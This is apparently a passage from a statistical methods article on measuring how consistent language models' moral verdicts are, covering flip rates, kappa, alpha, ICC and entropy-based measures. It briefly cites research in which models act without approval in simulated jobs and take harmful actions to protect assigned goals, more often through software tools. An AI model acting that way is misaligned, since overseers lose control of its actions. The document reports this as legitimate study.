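The noise floor also has to be calculated with the same statistic as the score. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured how often models chose one of two options, for instance which group of people to save, with and without a short cue such as the user's own preference. The cues moved the choice rates by 12 to 18 points on average, depending on the benchmark. Rerunning the prompts without cues moved the rates by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. That floor is low because each rate averages many answers, and it would be far too low for judging flips between single verdicts.

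### Flips in 2,939 quarrels

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit posts from January to March 2025 is the largest of these tests on everyday moral conflicts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. The researchers edited the posts in 11 ways and collected 129,156 judgments.

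Surface edits removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits rewrote the post in plain first-person or third-person language. Each persuasion cue was an added sentence in which the narrator expressed guilt, claimed innocence, cited other people's opinions or described a pattern of behavior.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues |
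|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and first-person retellings flipped 21.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Among the persuasion cues, a remark that other people thought the narrator was wrong had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points. Protesting the narrator's innocence backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points.

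A flip rate treats all changes in verdict alike, although some matter more to the person asking. Across all edits, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest changed the verdict but not the narrator's status, for example from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault". The share of flips that changed the narrator's status was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen.

Verdicts that blamed only one party were the most stable. The flip rate was 8.9% when the original verdict blamed only the other party, 29.8% when it blamed only the narrator, 50.6% when it blamed everyone and 54.0% when it blamed no one. The order is more trustworthy than the exact percentages because the paper's figures conflict. Since 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, these rates imply an overall flip rate of at least about 18%, but the paper reports 12.4%. It also gives the flip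 rate for "no one at fault" as 30.2% elsewhere.

Edits also flipped more verdicts on dilemmas where a model had already given different answers to identical prompts. Huang and Zhang found the same pattern under pushback, which had an effect nearly 40 points larger on questions a model answered inconsistently than on those it always answered the same way. But there were so many consistently answered questions that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most influenced by opposing opinions. An average flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the test's dilemmas a model answers inconsistently before any edits.

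Changing the instructions had larger effects than most changes to the story. On unaltered posts, moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5% of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed about as many. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest model on identical prompts, but moving its instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Claude. The change of location may not be the only cause, because the system prompts printed in the paper also define the verdicts more briefly and require a particular data format.

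Verdicts changed most when the models received only the post, without instructions or a list of verdicts, and replied freely. In that condition, 55% of verdicts differed from the originals. The share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. Some of these flips may be coding errors, since another model had to sort the free text into categories, and in a check of 59 replies its choice matched each human rater's only about half the time. But the answer format can matter even when there is no free text to sort. *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a Scimex news brief on an earlier study of self-driving-car dilemmas, reports that labeling the options with letters instead of numbers could change which one a chatbot chose.

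### Whether surface flips are only noise

The 7.5% flip rate for surface edits lies inside van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floor of 4% to 13%, but the two figures are not on the same scale. The floor is the share of unaltered posts that didn't get the same verdict in all three runs. If a model gives its less common verdict with probability $q$, the chance of this is

$$1 - q^3 - (1-q)^3 = 3q(1-q)$$

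A surface flip compares only one new verdict with a reference. Chance alone produces a flip with probability $2q(1-q)$ if the reference is a single run, and with probability $q$ if it is the model's usual verdict. At $q = 0.05$, these rates are 9.5% and 5%, while the three-run figure is 14.3%. The published floor is therefore 1.5 to 3 times as high as it should be for this comparison.

Dividing each model's floor by 3 and by 1.5 gives the range of surface flips to expect from chance.

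| Model | Posts without three identical verdicts | Flips expected from chance | Flips after surface edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |

The conversion assumes that a model switches between only two verdicts on any one post. With three or more, the expected flip rate would be somewhat higher, but it could never exceed the published floor. The surface flip rates of GPT-4.1 and Claude are above even that floor. Only DeepSeek's rate is well within the range expected from chance, while Qwen's is slightly above it. Averaging the four models hid these differences because DeepSeek's noise raised the floor for all of them.

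So trivial edits probably do affect most of these models, though only by a few percentage points. Part of the effect may even be justified, since some of the deleted "background" was arguably relevant, as in the post about body image.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, three times each. Each model's verdict varied across runs on 0 to 7 scenarios. Every model also gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten paraphrase pairs included. That is encouraging, but with only ten pairs, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points in either direction.

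Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) found much larger shifts in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical plant where a leak had begun and deciding whether to intervene without approval. Each scenario had five complete paraphrases at each of five severity levels, and they ran every version 100 times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of choosing a given action differed by as much as 99 percentage points between two paraphrases at the same level. The smallest maximum gap for any model was 46 points, for Mistral Large. A rate based on 100 runs has a standard error of at most 5 points, so sampling noise cannot explain gaps this large.

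These are worst cases, each the widest gap in any scenario at any level of severity. The scenarios were also designed to leave both choices defensible, so the results don't show that a typical paraphrase has a large effect. But Libert and colleagues rewrote the whole text, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits changed about a sentence. Even if a remark about the weather doesn't change a model's judgment, a full rewrite may change it substantially.

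### When a change in point of view changes the verdict

By the same conversion, chance would produce a flip rate of about 3% to 6%, so it explains at most a small part of the 24.3% rate for changes in point of view. This comparison does not establish whether the remaining flips are errors.

Verdict flips between first-person and third-person versions of a story look like errors if blame depends only on what people did, what they knew and what happened. Changing "I" to "the main person" doesn't change whether the narrator forgot a birthday. Someone asking for advice has no reason to expect grammar to affect the answer.

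But a first-person post is also testimony from someone with a stake in the outcome. A sensible listener may suspect that the narrator left something out, and may trust a neutral account more because it seems to come from an outsider. The narrator's voice can also reveal remorse or contempt that a neutral retelling obscures. On this view, the model is responding to evidence about the account's reliability and the narrator's character.

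After a neutral retelling, 1,852 flips moved the narrator from cleared to blamed and 1,254 went the other way. Distrust of narrators who tell their own story is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, since it would have produced mostly flips from blamed to cleared. The models may instead have been more lenient when narrators spoke in their own voice, which would be reasonable if that voice conveyed real remorse but hard to defend if it was merely likable. Changing "asshole" to "at fault" in the question could also have increased blame.

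*ABHBench* (2026) avoids that problem by keeping the scenario, dialogue and answer labels the same. Its prompts normally tell the model that it is an android making a decision. One test described the android in the third person instead, and the models' decisions still changed. However, this rewording also made the model an observer rather than the one acting, and people can reasonably hold themselves to stricter standards than they apply to others.

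In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o's average moral judgment score was 3.30 when it was told to imagine being the narrator, 1.82 when it was told to imagine being the narrator's opponent, and 2.72 from a third-person perspective. Llama 4 Maverick's scores followed the same order. The conflict was the same for both sides, so different facts can't explain the gap. But the model was instructed to take a side, and the change in score may partly reflect obedience to that instruction. A cleaner test would have each party tell the same facts in the first person, keep the model in the role of adviser, and ask the same question about the same person's conduct.

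## Agreement coefficients corrected for chance

Two runs can agree on most dilemmas simply because the model gives nearly all of them the same verdict. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 95% of dilemmas and, in each run, the "no" answers are assigned at random, regardless of the dilemmas' content. Both answers will be "yes" on 0.95² of the dilemmas and "no" on 0.05², so the two runs will agree 90.5% of the time.

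Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, asked eight models to choose between pairs of values, such as security and tradition, in seven professional fields. When Lee repeated some of the questions three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. But on questions about defense, six of the models chose security in at least 95% of the comparisons that included it. With a preference that strong, two otherwise unrelated runs would agree on those comparisons at least 90% of the time.

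A chance-corrected coefficient subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, from the observed agreement, $P_o$, and divides by the largest value that the difference could have:

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The main coefficients differ in how they calculate $P_e$.

### Kappa and alpha

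Cohen's kappa compares two runs. If $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of dilemmas that received verdict $k$ in the first and second run, then

$$P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\, p_{2k}$$

Kappa estimates chance agreement from each run's own distribution of verdicts, so it suits comparisons between two different setups, such as two prompt templates that may produce "yes" at different rates.

Fleiss' kappa handles any number of runs, provided that every dilemma has the same number of verdicts. If $r_{ik}$ of the $r$ runs gave dilemma $i$ the verdict $k$, and there are $n$ dilemmas, then

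$$P_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k \frac{r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r(r-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k \bar{p}_k^{\,2}$$

where $\bar{p}_k$ is the share of verdict $k$ across all runs. Pooling the runs makes sense for resampling, because repeated runs of an identical prompt are interchangeable.

Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing and ordered answers. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

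$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \quad D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c,k} o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck}, \quad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c,k} n_c\, n_k\, \delta^2_{ck}$$

Here $n$ is the number of verdicts that can be paired with another verdict on the same dilemma, and $n_c$ is how many of them are $c$. The term $o_{ck}$ counts how often $c$ and $k$ occur together on a dilemma. Each ordered pair from a dilemma with $m$ verdicts adds $1/(m-1)$ to the count, so a dilemma can have any number of verdicts from two upward. The penalty for a mismatch, $\delta^2_{ck}$, is 1 for unordered verdicts and the squared difference for ratings on an evenly spaced scale, where a gap of four points is penalized sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

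In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate twelve items from 1 to 5, and 7 of the 48 ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated as labels, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced. The last two values are higher because most of the disagreements are small. A researcher who grades moral wrongness from 1 to 5 therefore has to report which version was used. Treating refusals as missing data is risky because a model that answers a question in one run and refuses it in the next has behaved inconsistently, but the refusal is not counted as a disagreement.

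All three coefficients need a set of different dilemmas, and the invented data set contains only one. Fleiss' kappa can still be calculated by treating the five wordings as the dilemmas. The observed agreement within a wording is 0.787, and 80% of all verdicts are "yes", so $P_e$ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa is 0.33. Alpha, which makes a small correction for sample size, is 0.35. In this setup, however, a high value would indicate inconsistency, because it would mean that the verdict depends on the wording. To measure consistency, the rows must be dilemmas and the repeated verdicts must come from runs or wordings.

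### The same eight disagreements

The table shows kappa for two runs that give different verdicts on eight of 100 dilemmas, both when nearly all verdicts are "yes" and when the verdicts split evenly.

| | 95 "yes", 5 "no" in each run | 50 "yes", 50 "no" in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs "yes" | 91 | 46 |
| "Yes", then "no" | 4 | 4 |
| "No", then "yes" | 4 | 4 |
| Both runs "no" | 1 | 46 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
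| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Chance agreement was also higher in real data when one verdict was more common than the others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the format of their instructions on a sample chosen to contain equal numbers of four verdicts. Verdicts agreed 67.6% of the time with a kappa of 0.55, which implies a chance agreement of about 28%. In the full collection, over half of the verdicts blamed the other party. There, Qwen agreed with each of the other models at least 63.4% of the time, but its kappas were only 0.32 to 0.44. The lowest of these implies a chance agreement of at least 46%.

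### A paradox or the right answer

Many statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa a paradox. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive and attributes it to how kappa estimates chance agreement. In his view, chance agreement arises only when at least one rater guesses, which happens in only some cases, but kappa's formula treats every rating as if it could have been a guess.

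Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that a guess produces agreement half the time and estimates how often raters guess from how evenly they use the two categories. If $p$ is the average share of "yes", the chance term becomes

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4p(1-p) = 2p(1-p)$$

AC1's estimate of chance agreement is small when one verdict dominates. AC1 is 0.91 for the lopsided runs in the table and 0.84 for the balanced ones. Another alternative, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), fixes chance agreement at 50% for two verdicts, so it only rescales raw agreement and gives 0.84 in both cases.

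Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that kappa should fall when one category dominates, because high agreement is then easier to reach. They note that AC1's term for chance agreement, $2p(1-p)$, is the probability that two independent raters with the same share of "yes" answers will disagree. For a fixed level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the verdicts become more lopsided. In one of their examples, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those shares, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

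Gwet's example is less paradoxical than it looks, because the raters put seven people in the rarer category between them and never agreed on one. In the lopsided runs above, the second run repeated only one of the first run's five "no" verdicts, so someone who had received one of those five would have little reason to trust it. Kappa reflects this inconsistency, which is not apparent from the 92% agreement rate.

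But a mostly consistent model can still have a low kappa. If nearly every dilemma in a test deserves a "yes", even a good judge that makes a few random errors will score close to zero. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's objection with the view of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are very alike. On that view, a low kappa reflects both the model and the test, and the remedy is to add dilemmas that deserve a "no".

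Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's check of their rewritten dilemmas contains both situations. The two raters agreed on 98 of 100 items about whether the edit had changed the intended feature, but kappa was 0.00 because one rater answered "yes" every time, which makes kappa zero whatever the other rater answers. So few edits failed that the sample could hardly show whether the raters would recognize a failure. On unintended changes, their 75% agreement gave a kappa of −0.04, because raters who reported changes as often as these two did, but independently of each other, would have agreed on 76%. Here the raters did not tend to flag the same items, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low coefficients in general to the kappa paradox.

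Recent AI papers also disagree about whether to report kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are lopsided by design, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found 95.1% raw agreement, with 93.0% expected by chance, and calls the resulting kappa of 0.29 "more honest" than the raw figure.

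Raw agreement is better for estimating how often a user would get a different answer by asking again, while kappa is better for testing whether the model reliably distinguishes one dilemma from another. AC1 is harder to recommend for moral verdicts because its formula assumes that a model with a lopsided distribution of verdicts rarely guesses. A model that says "yes" 95% of the time regardless of the dilemma would get an AC1 of about 0.90.

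### Graded ratings and the intraclass correlation

Some tests ask a model to rate how wrong an act is instead of giving a verdict. The usual coefficient for such ratings is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It starts from a model of each rating, set out in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

Applied to moral ratings, $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is how far dilemma $i$ lies from it, $r_j$ is the general severity of wording or run $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is everything left over. With $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ as the variances of the three terms, the two main forms are

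$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Both give the share of variance that comes from differences between dilemmas, so they depend on how varied the dilemmas are. Suppose a model's ratings on a ten-point scale have a leftover variance of 1. On a test that ranges from white lies to murder, the variance between dilemmas might be 9, which gives an ICC of 0.90. On a test of borderline cases, that variance might be 1, and the ICC drops to 0.50 although the model is no noisier. Kappa is similarly sensitive to a dominant verdict.

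The ICC also depends on which form is used, so it is hard to interpret unless the form is stated. If a second wording makes every rating on the wide-ranging test two points harsher, the consistency form stays at 0.90 because the dilemmas keep their order and spacing, but the agreement form falls to 0.75. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, along with a simpler one-way version, because a gap between them reveals a systematic shift. Forms for the average of several ratings give higher values. On the borderline test, averaging five ratings would raise the ICC from 0.50 to 0.83.

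### Are models too uniform?

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used the ICC to argue that language models are too consistent. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the theft of a drug for a dying spouse, in three prompt styles. A judge model assigned each response to one of Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of responses. The paper reports an ICC above 0.90 for every model, compared with "well below 0.60" for humans, and describes the models as nearly robotic.

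Their appendix specifies a consistency ICC in which the models are the subjects and the dilemmas are the raters. It compares the variance between models with the variation that remains after removing each model's average and each dilemma's average. A high value means that the models keep their positions relative to one another from dilemma to dilemma. If all 13 models dropped two stages on the same dilemma, the value would not change, so it cannot show that models ignore the differences between dilemmas. If all 13 gave Stage 5 responses to every dilemma, the coefficient would be undefined because there would be no variance to compare.

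This design also produces one coefficient for the whole group, whereas the paper reports one for each model. A caption labels those values as the agreement form and describes DeepSeek V3.1's as "notably low", which is hard to reconcile with a value above 0.90. An ICC for a single model could treat the dilemmas as subjects and the model's repeated responses as raters, but a high value would then mean the model's stage *differs* reliably between dilemmas. For Qwen3-235B, whose responses were all Stage 6, this ICC would again be undefined.

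The published averages make the figure more puzzling. The models' mean stages range from 5.00 to 6.00, with a variance of about 0.07. Stages are whole numbers, so a model with a mean of 5.5 must be switching between stages. Across the 13 models, the variance within a model must therefore average at least 0.17. For single responses, that implies an ICC of about 0.3. Averaging the responses to each dilemma first would raise the ICC.

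The comparison with humans is not like for like on this evidence. Kasat and colleagues give no source for the 0.60 figure where they state it, and a human ICC would depend on how much the people sampled differed from one another. A fair comparison would require giving people the same dilemmas, scoring their answers the same way and using the same form of the coefficient.

Other results in the paper support the claim of uniformity more directly. The average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas, and every model's stages had a smaller standard deviation than the human benchmark of about 0.75. But stages describe the style of a justification, and the recommended actions differed greatly between dilemmas. Nearly all responses favored breaking the rule in the trolley problem and following it in a dilemma about a doctor telling the truth.

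### What to report

Very different data can produce similar coefficients. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged which action was preferable in 100 moral dilemmas. Each pair agreed on 65% to 68% of them in one set of decisions, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.32. That is close to the 0.29 in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, where raw agreement was 95.1%. Both values count as "fair" on a common scale of verbal labels, although raters disagreed far more often in the first study.

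The gap between raw agreement and kappa also depends on the benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) evaluated 21 judge models and found an average gap of 38.6 percentage points on one benchmark and 10.2 on another. Ranking models by kappas measured on different sets of dilemmas would therefore be misleading.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, so that readers can distinguish inconsistent judging from the effects of a dominant label. Moral consistency studies should do the same and add the distribution of verdicts. For two runs, the simplest way is to print the full table of verdict pairs. Readers can then calculate any of these coefficients and see how often the rarer verdict recurred.

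## Entropy and divergence of verdicts

Flip rates and agreement coefficients compare verdicts two at a time. Entropy takes the whole distribution of verdicts on a question and measures how spread out it is. If a model gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$, the Shannon entropy of its verdicts is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where a verdict that never occurs adds nothing. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. A model that always answers "yes" has an entropy of 0. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.469 bits, an 80/20 split 0.722 bits and an even split 1 bit. The scale is steepest near certainty. Going from 100% "yes" to 90% adds 0.469 bits, while going from 60% to 50% adds only 0.029, so an occasional odd answer from an otherwise steady model has a large effect.

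The maximum entropy for $K$ verdicts is $\log_2 K$. Normalized entropy divides by this maximum, so it lies between 0 and 1. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use it with their list of five verdicts. An 80/20 split between two verdicts has a normalized entropy of 0.72 on a yes-or-no question but only 0.31 on their list. Normalized entropies are therefore comparable only between tests with the same list of verdicts.

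Some researchers prefer a simpler figure, the share of runs that produced the most common answer. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, asked 19 model configurations to rate responsibility and similar matters ten times per condition. The median share was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. When only two verdicts are possible, this share and the entropy give the same information, but with more verdicts the entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are distributed. If 60% of the answers agree, the entropy is 0.97 bits when the other 40% are all the same, and 1.77 bits when they are split evenly among four alternatives.

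### From one wording to several

Scherrer and colleagues extended entropy to questions with several wordings. Their measures are based on the action likelihood, which for the invented data is the share of "yes" verdicts under each wording. Action entropy is the entropy of the verdicts under one wording.

Averaging the action likelihoods over all wordings gives the marginal action likelihood, here 0.80. Its entropy, the marginal action entropy, is 0.722 bits. This measures how uncertain the verdict is to someone who doesn't know which wording the model received.

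The average entropy per question form, or QF-E, reverses the order of these steps. It takes the entropy under each wording first and then the average:

$$\text{QF-E} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} H[A \mid z(x)]$$

Question-form consistency, or QF-C, measures how similar the distributions are to one another. It compares each wording's distribution with the average distribution $\bar{p}$, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

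$$\text{QF-C} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \text{KL}\big(p(A \mid z(x)) \,\big\|\, \bar{p}\big), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Averaging it over the wordings gives the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Wording | Share of "yes" | Entropy in bits | Divergence from the average in bits |
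|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.322 |
| B, C and E, each | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.053 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.841 |
| Average over all five | 0.8 | 0.458 | 0.264 |

QF-E is 0.458 bits and QF-C is 1 − 0.264, or 0.736. Wording D, which may be a different question, accounts for 64% of the total divergence. Excluding wording D raises QF-C to 0.967.

QF-C lies between 0 and 1 only when there are two possible verdicts and the logarithms have base 2. With five possible verdicts and five or more wordings, the divergence can reach 2.32 bits, and QF-C can fall to −1.32. Dividing the divergence by $\log_2 K$ keeps QF-C between 0 and 1.

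### The identity that joins them

The marginal entropy in the example, 0.722 bits, is the sum of 0.458 and 0.264. The same holds for any data, as long as the wordings have equal weights. Writing $p_z$ for the distribution under wording $z$ and splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two parts gives

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_z \text{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar{p}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_z\sum_a p_z(a)\log_2 p_z(a) - \sum_a \Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_z p_z(a)\Big)\log_2 \bar{p}(a)$$

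The first term on the right is −QF-E. The bracket in the second term is just $\bar{p}(a)$, which makes that term, with its minus sign, the marginal entropy. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{marginal entropy}} = \underbrace{\text{QF-E}}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{(1 - \text{QF-C})}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states the textbook rule that the mutual information of two variables equals the entropy of one minus the entropy that remains after learning the other. Here the variables are the verdict and the wording. In the invented data, learning the wording removes 0.264 of the 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, or 37%. The remaining 63% is chance variation under a fixed wording.

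### Confident under each wording, but not across them

Very different patterns of verdicts can produce the same marginal entropy. In the following examples, a model treats half of the wordings one way and half another.

| "Yes" under half of the wordings | "Yes" under the other half | QF-E | QF-C | Marginal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.286 | 1 | 0.286 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
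| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.722 | 0.722 | 1 |

A model that says "yes" 95% of the time under every wording and one that says "yes" half the time under every wording both get a perfect QF-C, because rewording makes no difference to either. The first model is confident and the second is maximally uncertain, so QF-C alone doesn't distinguish confident verdicts from random ones.

The model that switches from always "yes" to always "no" when the question is reworded is completely confident under each wording but completely inconsistent between them. Scherrer and colleagues consider this combination hard to interpret, since the model seems to have specific beliefs that change with the wording. The simplest explanation may be that the answers have little to do with morality. For example, a model that always picks option "A" has zero entropy under each form of the question, but the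 action it chooses changes whenever the options are swapped.

The 80/20 model is uncertain under each wording and also sensitive to the wording. With only two verdicts, the marginal entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, so the more uncertain a model is within wordings, the less its verdicts can diverge between them. The 80/20 model's QF-C of 0.722 therefore looks fairly good, even though its usual verdict reverses under half of the wordings.

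### The MoralChoice survey

Scherrer and colleagues designed these measures for MoralChoice, their 2023 survey of 28 models. The models came from seven developers and ranged from one with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. The scenarios test ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive", which the survey takes from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The 687 clear scenarios have an obviously better action, while the 680 ambiguous ones do not. One of the ambiguous ones concerns a terminally ill mother who asks for help to end her life. (The paper gives a total of 1,767 scenarios, but the two sets add up to 1,367.)

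Depending on which of the three question templates was used, the model had to give the letter of its preferred action, repeat that action, or say whether it preferred the first action to the second. Each model received each of the six forms five times for a clear scenario and ten times for an ambiguous one, for a total of about 61,000 queries per model.

In the clear scenarios, most models strongly favored the commonsense action. Six of the smallest models were much less certain, for two different reasons that marginal entropy alone would not have distinguished. Three small OpenAI models, including text-ada-001, were confident under each question form but inconsistent between forms. Scherrer and colleagues read these models' responses and found that the choices changed with the order of the options and with the template. The other three, Google's flan-t5-small and two small BLOOMZ models,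 were consistent between forms but uncertain under each of them.

In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, as the designers expected. Seven models, including GPT-4 and claude-v1.3, still had clear preferences, with an average marginal entropy of about 0.7 bits. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave several of these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases. The open models, most of which were trained only on academic tasks, were mostly uncertain.

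The survey classed a model as uncertain if its QF-E was above 0.7 and as inconsistent if its QF-C was below 0.6. Most models were confident, some of them consistent and others not. No model could have been both uncertain and inconsistent, because a QF-E above 0.7 and a divergence above 0.4 add up to more than the 1 bit available with two actions. The consistency threshold is also lenient, since the 80/20 model in the table above would pass it.

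The survey also handles refusals poorly. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) points out that the survey instructed models not to refuse, excluded refusals and invalid answers, and set the likelihood to one half when a form produced no valid answer. A model that refused all ten times would therefore count as maximally uncertain under that form, although it behaved the same way every time. If it refused nine times and answered "yes" once, it would count as certain. Treating refusal as a third verdict would avoid both results.

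### Later models

Most models are no longer undecided on the ambiguous scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer reused 302 of them with the same six forms and found that the median probability of breaking the moral rule was below 0.5 for 19 of their 22 models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For most developers, newer models were more likely than older ones to follow the rule, and their probability of breaking it was often below 0.25.

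The choice of scenarios may explain part of the contrast with 2023. Sauter and Schirmer kept only scenarios where annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule, which probably made the scenarios easier to decide. But this cannot explain the difference between older and newer models, because both received the same scenarios.

Sauter and Schirmer averaged over question forms to keep the wording from influencing their results. Such an average can hide inconsistency, and the identity limits how much. Divergence between forms can't exceed the marginal entropy, so the average guarantees high consistency only when it is close to 0 or 1. If the average probability of rule-breaking in a scenario is 0.05, QF-C must be at least 0.71, but if it is 0.25, QF-C could be as low as 0.19.

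Greater decisiveness also doesn't make a model hard to sway. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell, before the MoralChoice scenarios. They read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from four models, which removes sampling error from the action likelihood, and averaged over both option orders. In clear scenarios, unpleasant stories made every model less likely to follow the moral rule. The average drop was more than 30 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered that model's probability, so much of the drop probably came from adding any text at all.

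*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applied marginal action entropy to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3, but repeated the same query six times per scenario instead of rewording it. The resulting score is closer to an ordinary action entropy and doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. All four models were generally consistent, and o3 varied the most. The form of the response can also matter. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, the model facing the same conflict took harmful actions more often when it acted through a software tool than when it chose between stated options.

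### Does entropy predict flips?

If a model's verdict on a dilemma already varies between runs, a small edit might be enough to change it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on the 200 posts they had sampled 15 times. The average normalized entropy was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. One differing verdict among 15 already gives a post an entropy of 0.15, so GPT-4.1's average means it gave the same verdict all 15 times on at least 71% of the posts.

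Using the same runs to calculate both entropy and flips would have inflated the correlation between them, because an unusual verdict in the reference run raises the entropy and also makes later verdicts look like flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided this by calculating entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counting an edited version as a flip if its verdict differed from the one in run 1. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

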